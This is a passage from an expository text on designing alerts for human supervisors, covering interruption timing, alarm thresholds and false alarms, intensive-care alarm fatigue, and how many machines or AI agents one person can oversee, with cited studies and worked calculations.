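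The students wanted notifications about their current task at a fine or medium breakpoint, while they still had the task in mind, and general news at a coarse one. So if an AI agent has a question about the file its user is editing, the best moment to ask may be when the user finishes a function, even though they would be easier to interrupt after closing the editor.

### Batches

Batching is the simplest alternative, since it needs no model of the person. The machine collects alerts and delivers them together at fixed times, so people are interrupted less often and can plan around the interruptions.

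One drawback of batching is delay. With a batch every 15 minutes, a message waits seven and a half minutes on average. In the email example, that delay loses 0.15 points for a routine message and 3.75 for an urgent one, and an urgent message that just misses a batch loses twice as much. A designer can exempt urgent messages, but the policy then depends on how well the classifier recognizes them. In *Calm Agent*, a proposal for AI agents that fit around other work, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) see the same danger in grouping agents' requests, since a group may contain a decision that cannot wait.

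A batch also takes longer to clear than a single alert. In McFarlane's scheduled condition, about seven matching tasks had accumulated by each switch, and players had to finish them all before they could see the game again. To save a diplomat, players had to bounce him three times within 14 seconds of his jump. The time away from the game probably explains why players saved the fewest diplomats in this condition, even though it interrupted them least often. Batching suits a supervisor only if their other work can stop safely.

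### Suggestions from AI assistants

More recent work has tested timing in programming assistants that offer help without being asked. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 such offers, of which developers used 53%, ignored or failed to notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They used 73% of offers that came after they changed several lines of code, 69% after they wrote a comment, and 67% after they ran the program. Finishing a block of code was the most frequent trigger but not among the most effective, perhaps because many messages only acknowledged the finished code and offered further help. Comments were also an ambiguous signal, since some developers write them as instructions to the assistant and others as notes to themselves.

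*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of developers doing their ordinary work, also found that timing affected whether they engaged with suggestions. It recommends offering suggestions at clear boundaries, such as a failed build or a test run, and making mid-task suggestions less prominent. A failed build is an especially good time because the developer has to stop anyway and probably wants help.

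Timing may matter even more outside programming. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study of 18 people who accepted identical suggestions three times as often when they considered the timing appropriate. Timing accounted for 40% of the variation in acceptance. The true effect is probably smaller, because the participants judged the timing themselves, and someone who welcomes a suggestion is likely to think well of its timing.

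*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) separates an event that gives the system an opportunity to check whether help is relevant, such as a pause, from the more specific conditions that determine whether it should offer any. An assistant that speaks at every opportunity will annoy people even when its timing is good, because it will sometimes have nothing useful to say.

### Waiting for an agent

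AI agents also make people wait. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents about waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. Ten said they often watched the agent in case it made a mistake, which felt like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to another work task, and some then stayed away longer than they meant to. One had trouble noticing that a run had finished even while watching for it.

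People waiting for an agent are easy to interrupt to some extent, but an interruption can still add to their mental workload. Pu and colleagues built a side panel called Sidecar, which lets the person discuss the task with a second assistant during the wait and points out decisions the agent has made. In a test, 16 people felt less scattered and spent less time away from the task, but their mental workload went up. Some of the extra effort was useful thinking about the task, and some went into working out what suggestions meant, especially when they were several steps ahead of the agent.

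The people interviewed wanted help that they could start themselves and easily ignore, and one expected to react to anything more insistent with "don't tell me what to do". This favors negotiation over mediation for optional help, but the argument is weaker when the agent has stopped and needs an answer, because a question that is easy to ignore can leave the agent idle. A reliable signal at the end of each run would also let people leave without having to keep checking.

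### The form of an alert

When a message can't wait long for a better moment, the designer can still make the alert less disruptive. Orvlet, a prototype by Jin and colleagues, shows an agent's question at the edge of the screen and keeps it there until the person reads or dismisses it. It does not move the cursor into the reply box, so someone who is typing can finish their sentence. Jin and colleagues have not reported a test of whether people notice these questions in time.

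An alert can also indicate how important it is. Iqbal and Bailey cite an experiment by Gluck and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when more useful notifications were also more conspicuous. If every alert sounds the same, the person has to stop working and read each one to find out whether it could have waited.

### When a car hands back control

Deferring an alert is useless when harm is seconds away. Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions but signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. The driver may be reading or watching a film, but a crash is so much worse than a disruptive alert that the disruption hardly affects the decision. The designer has to decide how early to send this takeover request.

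*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, divides the required warning into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

Takeover time is how long the driver needs to respond, and the buffer is the time left to deal with the situation. The designer has to estimate both before the car sends the request. In experiments, researchers can measure the response time and count the remaining time as the buffer.

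A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers needed a little under three seconds on average to take over from an automated car. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that kept their eyes off the road, and were faster when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. At 120 kilometers an hour, a car covers about 100 meters in three seconds. The average is a poor basis for a safety limit, because the slowest drivers may need several times as long. The meta-analysis also found more variation between drivers in conditions with longer average times.

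Drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they understand the traffic around them. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally made worse decisions. The meta-analysis also found shorter takeover times in more urgent situations, so a short takeover time may mean only that the driver had no time to look around.

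Full recovery can take much longer. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize when the car handed back control in response to their looking away from the road. It took about ten seconds when handovers came at regular, predictable intervals. This supports using the scheduled method in cars, which can often predict a handover, such as one at a motorway exit, minutes ahead.

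*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) adds eye-movement evidence suggesting that drivers are less aware of their surroundings after taking over from automation than when they have been driving all along. Participants found short time budgets more demanding, but the length of the budget did not clearly affect where they looked.

The review argues that the time budget should adapt to the situation, because a fixed one will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. But a car can't warn the driver about a hazard before detecting it. If it first detects a stopped truck 200 meters ahead at 120 kilometers an hour, the driver gets six seconds at most, which is probably enough to grab the wheel but not to check whether the next lane is clear. For such cases the car has to be able to brake by itself. An alert can replace automatic action only if the person has time to understand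 the situation and respond.

### Matching the timing to the case

The table applies these findings to alerts in general. Its limits of a few minutes come from office work, so a designer should replace them with limits based on measurements of the supervisor's own busy periods.

| How soon delay does harm | Person easy to interrupt | Person hard to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Immediate alert with sound or vibration; automatic action if there is too little time to regain awareness | The same |
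| Minutes | Immediate alert | Quiet signal now, full alert at the next breakpoint or after a few minutes at most |
| Hours | Next breakpoint, sooner if it concerns the current task | Next coarse breakpoint or scheduled batch |
| No deadline | Available when the person looks | The same |

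## Setting the threshold of an imperfect alarm

A well-timed alert is little use if it is false. Heart monitors, smoke detectors and programs that scan code for security flaws all work from uncertain evidence. A typical detector scores how suspicious each case looks and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but causes more false alarms, so the designer has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

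### The cost-ratio threshold

Suppose the evidence in a case gives a real problem the probability *p*. An alert is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and the false alarm then costs *F*. Silence is a mistake with probability *p*, and the miss then costs *M*. Both costs are differences from what the right choice would have led to. An alert has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*) · *F* is less than *p* · *M*, which means when

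*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the machine should alert when a problem is more likely than not. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it should alert whenever the probability of a problem exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

This is the alerting rule in another form. In the email example, silence about an urgent message loses 15 points over 30 minutes, while an alert loses 5.75, so a miss is 9.25 points worse than an alert. An alert about a routine message also loses 5.75 points but saves 0.6, so a false alarm is 5.15 points worse than silence. The formula gives 5.15/(9.25 + 5.15), or about 0.36, the same threshold as before.

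The base rate is not in the formula because *p* already includes it. Many detectors produce a raw score that does not include the base rate, so the designer has to add it. By Bayes' theorem, the machine should alert when the evidence is at least (*F*/*M*) · (1 − *b*)/*b* times as likely in a case with a problem as in one without, where *b* is the base rate. If one case in 1,000 has a problem and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence has to be about ten times as likely.

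### Why rare problems make most alerts false

Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases have a problem, and a detector catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the harmless cases. It raises 90 true alerts and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900), so its predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, is about 1.8%.

Such an alarm can still be worth having. With no alarm, the 100 problems lead to a loss of 10,000 points. With this one, the loss is 5,995 points, with 1,000 from the ten misses and 4,995 from the false alarms. The table compares this threshold with higher ones on the same detector, assuming that the scores of harmless cases and real problems follow overlapping bell curves of the same width.

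| Threshold | Problems caught | False alarms | Predictive value | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | 0 | | 10,000 |
| Low | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 5,995 |
| Medium | 75 | 1,199 | 5.9% | 3,699 |
| High | 50 | 170 | 23% | 5,170 |

The medium threshold is best according to the cost formula. Even at that threshold, the person gets 16 false alarms for every real problem, so a high share of false alarms does not by itself show that a designer has set the threshold badly.

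An alarm's threshold can be too low even when its predictive value is above the minimum set by the cost formula. The low threshold's predictive value of 1.8% exceeds the required 1%, but it is an average over all the alerts, including the most suspicious cases. A case that only just triggers an alert at that threshold has less than a 0.2% chance of being real. The designer should compare the required 1% with the chance that these borderline cases are real, because they are the ones that a change in the threshold would add or remove.

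### Two detectors in series

The table covers only the alert, but a person usually then decides what to do about it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed this arrangement for automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms. An automated monitor makes preprogrammed decisions about the state of a process and alerts a human monitor, who judges the case again. The alarm and the person are two detectors in series, each with its own accuracy and threshold.

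In the simplest version, the person looks only after an alert and judges independently of the alarm, so their detection rates multiply, as do their false-alarm rates. If the low-threshold alarm catches 90% of problems and the person recognizes 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%. If the person wrongly acts on 2% of the 4,995 false alarms, that leaves about 100 wrong actions. This seems to favor a low threshold, since the person can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a problem the alarm missed.

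But someone has to check the alarms, and at two minutes each, the low threshold requires about 170 hours of work for every 100,000 cases, the medium one 42 hours and the high one 7.

The alarm's threshold should also affect how much evidence the person needs before acting on an alert. Suppose that acting means stopping a production line, that a needless stop costs 20 points and that failing to stop for a real problem costs 100. By the cost formula, the person should stop the line if the probability of a problem is above one in six. After a high-threshold alert the probability is 23%, so the alert alone justifies a stop. After a low-threshold alert it is 1.8%, and the person should stop the line only if what they see is at least 11 times as likely with a problem as without one. Some real problems will not produce evidence that strong, so even a tireless and perfectly rational person will dismiss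 them.

Real people may also check less carefully when most alerts are false. Suppose they act on 40% of the real alerts at the low threshold, 70% at the medium one and 95% at the high one. The alarm and the person together catch 36, 52.5 and 47.5 problems, and the total losses in the table become 11,395, 5,949 and 5,420. The high threshold is now the best, and the low one is worse than having no alarm. These response rates are invented, and experiments would be needed to show whether false alarms change people's responses this much.

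### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance means leaving the machine alone when there is no alert. For example, a pilot complies by turning on the heating when a light warns of ice in the carburetor, and relies on the light by not thinking about ice while it is off.

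False alarms can be expected to reduce compliance, and misses to reduce reliance. People who have seen many false alarms will be slow to respond to the next alert. People who know that the alarm misses problems will watch the machine themselves, which takes attention from their other work.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no aid, and another quarter had a perfect aid that alerted them to every failure. The rest had one of two aids that were right in 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but raised false alarms in 32 of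 the 40 normal trials. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose aid missed some failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound, about as fast as students with the perfect aid. Students whose aid raised false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no aid. The students who got false alarms probably checked the gauge first, which was sensible because 44% of their alerts were false. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

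False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that raised them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick whenever the aid was silent. Yet even then they tracked the ball worse than students with the perfect aid. Tracking error was 243 with false alarms and 182 with misses, compared with roughly 100 to 130 with a perfect aid or none. The difference in tracking between the two imperfect aids was not significant, but students with the false alarms were worse at judging the gauge.

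Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts may be disruptive in themselves, or that false alarms lower trust in the whole aid because they are easy to notice. A person may never find out about a miss, but in this experiment the screen told students after every trial whether they had been right, so they were more likely to learn of misses than most supervisors are. However, the groups were very small, and few real products raise a false alarm in 80% of normal cases.

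Broader evidence better fits Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that compliance rose with the share of alerts that were real, while reliance rose with the share of silences that were correct. People also checked the evidence for themselves more often when the aid performed worse. In Schuler's own experiment, people adjusted their responses to alerts and to silence independently. False alarms may therefore affect reliance mainly when they are as common as they were for Dixon's students.

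For rare problems, the danger is mostly to compliance. In the example of 100,000 cases, silence is correct 99.99% of the time at the low threshold and 99.95% at the high one, a difference too small for an operator to notice from experience. The predictive value of an alert rises from 1.8% to 23%. An operator could easily learn to distrust the alerts at the low threshold but would have little reason to distrust the silence at either, even though the high threshold misses five times as many problems.

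### When an aid is worse than none

In the joystick experiment, students did worse with either imperfect aid than with no aid, even though they could always read the gauge themselves. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid has to be to help. They combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scoring each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, and fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all cases it judged correctly. The line crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to harm performance than improve it.

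The evidence for the 70% figure is weak, though people often quote it as a rule. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Separation Management* (2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using effect sizes instead of statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a similar crossover of 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found any harm from an aid, and without them there would have been no crossover to estimate. Both came from the same research group, and one was the joystick experiment.

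A limit on reliability also means little when problems are rare. In the example, the low-threshold alarm easily meets the limit because it judges 95% of cases correctly, although 98% of its alerts are false. An alarm that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with Conflict Probe, a program that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead which aircraft will come too close together. Its reliability was above 65% if they counted every harmless pair of aircraft that it had correctly ignored, and below 65% if they counted none. They preferred predictive value because it is meaningful to controllers, but across the 12 studies they found no reliable relationship between predictive value and how much an aid helped.

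### Crying wolf

The slower responses to real failures in the joystick experiment are an example of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond late or not at all to real alerts after too many false ones. The effect is easy to produce in a laboratory but harder to find among air traffic controllers.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. Each alert warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47 percent were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there came too close no more often than elsewhere. Controllers had often begun to respond to the conflict before the alert.

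The most likely explanation is that the alert is only a backup for controllers, who are already watching the traffic and can see whether two aircraft are converging. In Sorkin and Woods's terms, they also judge cases that the alarm does not pass on. Someone who sees nothing until an alert arrives has much less information, so the result should not reassure a designer whose users work that way. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

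The share of false alerts can be much higher than 47%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. They based this partly on whether controllers responded, so some real alerts that controllers ignored may have counted as nuisances. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a system covering West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false. Few people would take such a system seriously for long, however they respond to a false-alert rate of 47%.

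### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive care units have some of the best records of what happens when many detectors monitor for rare events. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital throughout March 2013. There were 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

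Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure depends heavily on a few patients. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat.

Many of the true alarms did not require treatment. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, and 502 of them were true. Of those, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

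Drew and colleagues describe several ways to reduce alarms, some of which don't require accepting more misses. One patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. The heart rate alarms and the alarms for the irregular rhythm itself averaged 211 an hour for six days. Raising that patient's limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have removed most of them. In the cardiac unit, 91% of alarms for a possible shortage of blood to the heart ended within a minute, but the diagnosis requires the change to last at least a minute. A short delay would have removed those alarms at little risk. The monitors could also have used all seven available electrical views of the heart, because one view was often clear when the others were not. A better detector can reduce both false alarms and misses,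 whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

Reported rates of false alarms vary widely. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of studies in intensive care, reports that 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent reviews. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed only 15.3% of alarms as false. The studies partly measure different things. An alarm can be correct and still need no action, as when a patient's oxygen dips briefly and recovers on its own, but it interrupts the nurse just as a false alarm does.

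Alarm loads in intensive care remain high. In *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*, Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues (2024) counted about 122 alarms per bed per day in two ordinary units of a Berlin hospital in the winter of 2020–21, and 151 in temporary units for COVID-19 patients. Staff in the temporary units reported more alarm fatigue, but many of them had little experience of intensive care and all were working in a pandemic, so the alarms may not be the cause.

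Showing that alarms make staff respond worse requires more than counting them. In 2010, a patient at an American hospital died after repeated alarms for a low heart rate that nobody on the unit remembered hearing, and federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* provides more systematic evidence, covering 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals in October and November 2023. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less serious ones after 132 seconds. With 250 more alarms an hour, roughly the difference between the quietest and busiest times of day, these responses would be about 2 and 52 seconds slower, respectively. Staff are also busier at such times, so false alarms may not be the cause. Even if they are, staff still seem to respond quickly to the most serious alarms, which they can do only because the monitor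 separates the two levels.

### Graded alarms

When an alarm with a single threshold goes off, the person hears the same sound whether the probability of a problem is 2% or 80%. A graded alarm uses two or more levels to show how likely the problem is, such as a "caution" above the medium threshold in the table and a "warning" above the high one.

Of the 100,000 cases, 220 would raise warnings, and 50 of those (23%) would be real problems. Another 1,054 would raise cautions, and 25 of those (2.4%) would be real. The alarm would catch the same 75 problems as with the medium threshold alone, but the person would know which alerts to check first.

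The few experiments on this are less encouraging than the arithmetic. Schuler told some people in advance how often an aid's alerts and silences would be right, and they adjusted their behavior only slightly faster than people who had to learn it by experience. However, this information described the aid's overall record, not the probability that a particular alert was right. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid gave a verdict on each case and an estimate of its certainty. People performed close to the level predicted by the least efficient models of how a person and an aid could combine their judgments. People apparently do not weigh an aid's certainty against their own evidence very well, even when they are shown it.

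A design can avoid some of this difficulty by delivering each grade of alert differently. A warning could sound immediately, while a caution could wait in a list for the next breakpoint. People can then give the more likely problems more attention without doing any arithmetic. But if they learn that 98% of the list is false, they may stop reading it. If each false caution subtracts a point, as in the table, the cautions are worth sending only if people act on at least 41% of the real problems among them. The penalty is probably smaller for an item in a quiet list, so a lower percentage would be enough, but a designer should still place a few known problems in the list to test whether people check it.

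## Sharing one supervisor among several machines

When one person supervises several machines, alerts compete with each other as well as with the supervisor's other work, because a machine that needs help has to wait while the supervisor deals with another. The alerting rule accounts for the harm an alert does to the supervisor's own work, but not for this delay.

### Fan-out

Two quantities largely determine how many machines a person can supervise. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to put it back on course. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is how long it takes to reach the next obstacle or turning point. Its interaction time is how long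 the user takes to see where the robot is, choose a new direction and enter it. Interaction time is hard to measure because the user usually spends most of it thinking.

A machine with neglect time *NT* and interaction time *IT* takes up a share *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the supervisor's time. The number of such machines that would fill all of it is the fan-out:

FO = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

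Suppose a machine works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. It takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out is 5. The supervisor could spend 3 minutes on each of five machines in turn and get back to the first just as it needed help again. Only four machines would be working at any moment, because the supervisor would be helping the fifth.

Halving the interaction time or doubling the neglect time would raise the fan-out in this example to 9, but the two times are not independent. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run for much longer on its own, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user gains nothing. A designer can also lengthen the neglect time by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A coding agent that runs for an hour and then needs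 half an hour of review has a fan-out of 3, the same as one that runs for ten minutes and needs five minutes of review.

Neglect time also depends on the supervisor. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users often stepped in before the robot detected a problem, for example when they saw it wandering into a dead end. People who do not trust a robot step in even sooner. If the supervisor in the example checks each machine after six minutes, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3, although the machines are no worse. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes how long a robot can operate by itself from how long a person estimates it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the person's estimate affects how close the team gets to that limit. In that study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated fan-out.

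A reliable alert can close some of this gap by making such early checks unnecessary, but only if the machine can detect its own problems. Olsen and Goodrich's robot can detect when it has hit a tree but not when it is in a dead end.

### Requests that arrive at random

The fan-out formula assumes that the machines take turns. In practice, they sometimes need help at the same time and sometimes leave the supervisor with nothing to do. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the effect. Carbonell also modeled a pilot's instruments as a queue, but an instrument keeps working while it waits for the pilot to look at it.

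Suppose that neglect and interaction times vary at random around their averages and follow exponential distributions, which means that a machine is as likely to stop in the next minute whether it has been running for one minute or for twenty. With *N* machines, the supervisor is idle for a share of the time equal to

*p*₀ = 1 / Σₖ [*N*! / (*N* − *k*)!] · (*IT*/*NT*)ᵏ,

where *k* runs from 0 to *N*. For five machines the terms are 1, 1.25, 1.25, 0.94, 0.47 and 0.12, which add up to 5.02, so the supervisor is idle about 20% of the time and busy about 80%. A supervisor who is busy 80% of the time and spends three minutes on each request answers one every 3.75 minutes or so. Each answer produces 12 minutes of work, so on average about 3.2 machines are working. Each machine gets an answer about every 18.7 minutes. Working and getting help account for 15 of those, and the machine spends the other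 3.7 waiting. The average wait is therefore longer than the help itself.

| Machines | Supervisor busy | Average wait (minutes) | Machines working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 | 3.9 |

Even if the supervisor never rests, no more than four machines can be working on average, however many there are, because each three minutes of help yields only 12 minutes of work. Going from six machines to eight adds about a third of a working machine on average and nearly doubles the wait for help. The supervisor might as well have eight if waiting only leaves a cheap program idle, but even four may be too many if a waiting machine can do damage.

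The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the machines stop independently. Five coding agents that depend on the same test server will all stop when it goes down, and the supervisor will receive five requests at once.

### Waits that nobody notices

A request can also wait because the supervisor doesn't know about it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, where UAVs are unmanned aircraft, add both kinds of waiting to the fan-out formula:

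FO = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

*WT* is the time a machine waits in the queue plus the time it needs help without the supervisor noticing. With the 3.7-minute wait from the example, the fan-out falls from 5 to about 2.8. That figure is too low because a supervisor with fewer machines would have a shorter queue. The formula gives 3.7 for three machines, where the wait is 1.4 minutes, and 3.2 for four, so the limit is three machines. Cummings and Mitchell offer the corrected formula as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many machines a person will manage.

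To measure the waits, they had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on missions against enemy air defenses. The aircraft flew their planned routes automatically. The operators had to approve arming and firing weapons and change the plans when something unexpected happened, which it did seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another. Each group of three people used a different version of the display. One showed the schedule as a table of text and another as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them. In the fourth and most automated version, the aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

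Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. They averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. Only three people used each display, so the comparison between displays is weak evidence, but unnoticed waits made up a large share of waiting time in every group. The queueing example assumes that the supervisor notices every request at once, so it leaves out the larger source of waiting in this experiment.

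Unnoticed requests can also make a supervisor look less busy. If the supervisor in the example takes two minutes to notice each request, the average number of working machines falls from 3.2 to 3.0, while the supervisor's busy share falls from 80% to 74%. A manager who saw only the busy share might add a machine, when a better alert would help more.

The display that warned of busy periods did surprisingly badly. Its users became fixated on solving the scheduling problems it predicted, and in the busier session they left aircraft waiting unnoticed for significantly longer than people with the most automated display. Following a suggestion could also create a new conflict elsewhere in the schedule. Alerts about possible future problems compete for attention with machines that need help now.

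Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In the example, a supervisor is busy 69% of the time with four machines and 80% with five. The 70% figure is a rule of thumb from particular simulations, but it is a reason to avoid the original formula's assumption that the supervisor is busy all the time. Waiting times also rise steeply near full load, so a small increase in requests lengthens waits more for a busy supervisor than for an idle one. A busy supervisor has less time to look around, so the unnoticed waits probably grow too. In the experiment, both kinds of waiting were significantly longer in the session with more replanning.

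### Which machine to help first

When several machines need help, answering them in order of arrival ignores that some lose more by waiting than others. Helping the most urgent one first is not always best either, because it may take so long to fix that the supervisor could have got several others working in the meantime.

One way to rank the requests is to imagine a fee for each minute of the supervisor's time. Helping a stopped machine is worthwhile if the fee is zero. The machine's priority index is the fee at which leaving it alone would be just as good, and the supervisor helps the machine with the highest index. Mathematicians call this the Whittle index and the underlying problem a restless bandit. "Bandit" comes from the slot machines in an older version of the problem, and "restless" means that the machines' condition keeps changing even when nobody attends to them.

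For a machine that only works or stops, the index is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the loss for each minute the machine is not working. With help, every cycle of *NT* + *IT* minutes loses *h* · *IT* and incurs a fee for *IT* minutes. Without help, the machine loses *h* every minute. The two are equal when the fee per minute is

*h* · *NT* / *IT*.

Suppose machine A loses 1 point a minute when it stops, works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, which gives it an index of 4. Machine B loses 2 points a minute, works alone for 5 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, which gives it an index of 2. When both have stopped, the supervisor should help A first, even though B loses points twice as fast. If these are the only two machines and the times are exponentially distributed, the average loss is 1.34 points a minute when A always has priority and 1.40 when B does. These figures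 assume that the supervisor can switch from B to A the moment A stops, without losing any time. Since people need time to get back into a task, the advantage of putting A first would be smaller in practice and could disappear.

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, use this index for a more complicated case, a fleet of delivery robots with several human operators. Each robot moves through a series of points in a city. At each point, it has some probability of moving on by itself and some probability of getting stuck until an operator helps. An operator can also take over a robot that is not stuck to get it through a difficult spot. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of robots, so the best overall plan quickly becomes impossible to compute. The index is calculated separately for each robot, so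 the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the fleet.

The index works only if raising the fee never makes it worthwhile to help a robot that was better left alone at a lower fee. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions that guarantee this for their robots. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index policy's cost stayed within about 13% of the lowest possible cost. With up to 25 robots, it beat three simpler kinds of policy. The worst policy sent operators only to robots that were already stuck, which suggests that a machine should sometimes alert its supervisor before it fails.

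These results all come from simulations in which the computer has every robot's probabilities and the robots do not affect one another. The simulated operators are identical and never tire or lose track of which robot they are helping.

### Agents that can search, work or ask

A stuck robot in that model needs a person, but an AI agent that lacks information can often find it without help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a manager who has assigned a purchase to each of several agents. Each agent is missing a requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may appear in the records of earlier orders.

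Time is divided into periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once, do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement, or wait. It can also send the manager a question, carry on while the question is pending, and withdraw it if a search finds the answer first. In each period, the manager is available with a fixed probability and, when available, answers at most one question. Each period in which a task is unfinished adds a penalty, which is higher for urgent tasks. Each search, question sent and answer given also adds a penalty.

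Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. If *p* is the initial probability that it is there, and a search finds an answer that is there with probability *α*, the probability that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, this is 30% at the start, 21% after one failure and 14% after two. Suppose an agent has nothing left to do except find the answer and has already asked. It should keep searching, when the manager is not available, as long as

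*q*(*k*) · (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*,

where *η* is the cost of an answer, *w* the cost of each period of delay, *a* the probability that the manager is available and *c* the cost of a search. If *η* and *w* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above one in 30, so the agent should give up after five failures.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without. An idle agent wastes time while it waits for the manager, so it should often search the records first. An agent with other work can do that work while it waits, but a search would delay it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding a single unit of other work raises the probability that the manager ends up answering from 50% to 75%. Allowing an agent to withdraw its question can have a similar effect. In the same example, it also raises that probability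 from 50% to 75%, and it lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. Judging agents by how rarely they ask would therefore rule out some of the best policies.

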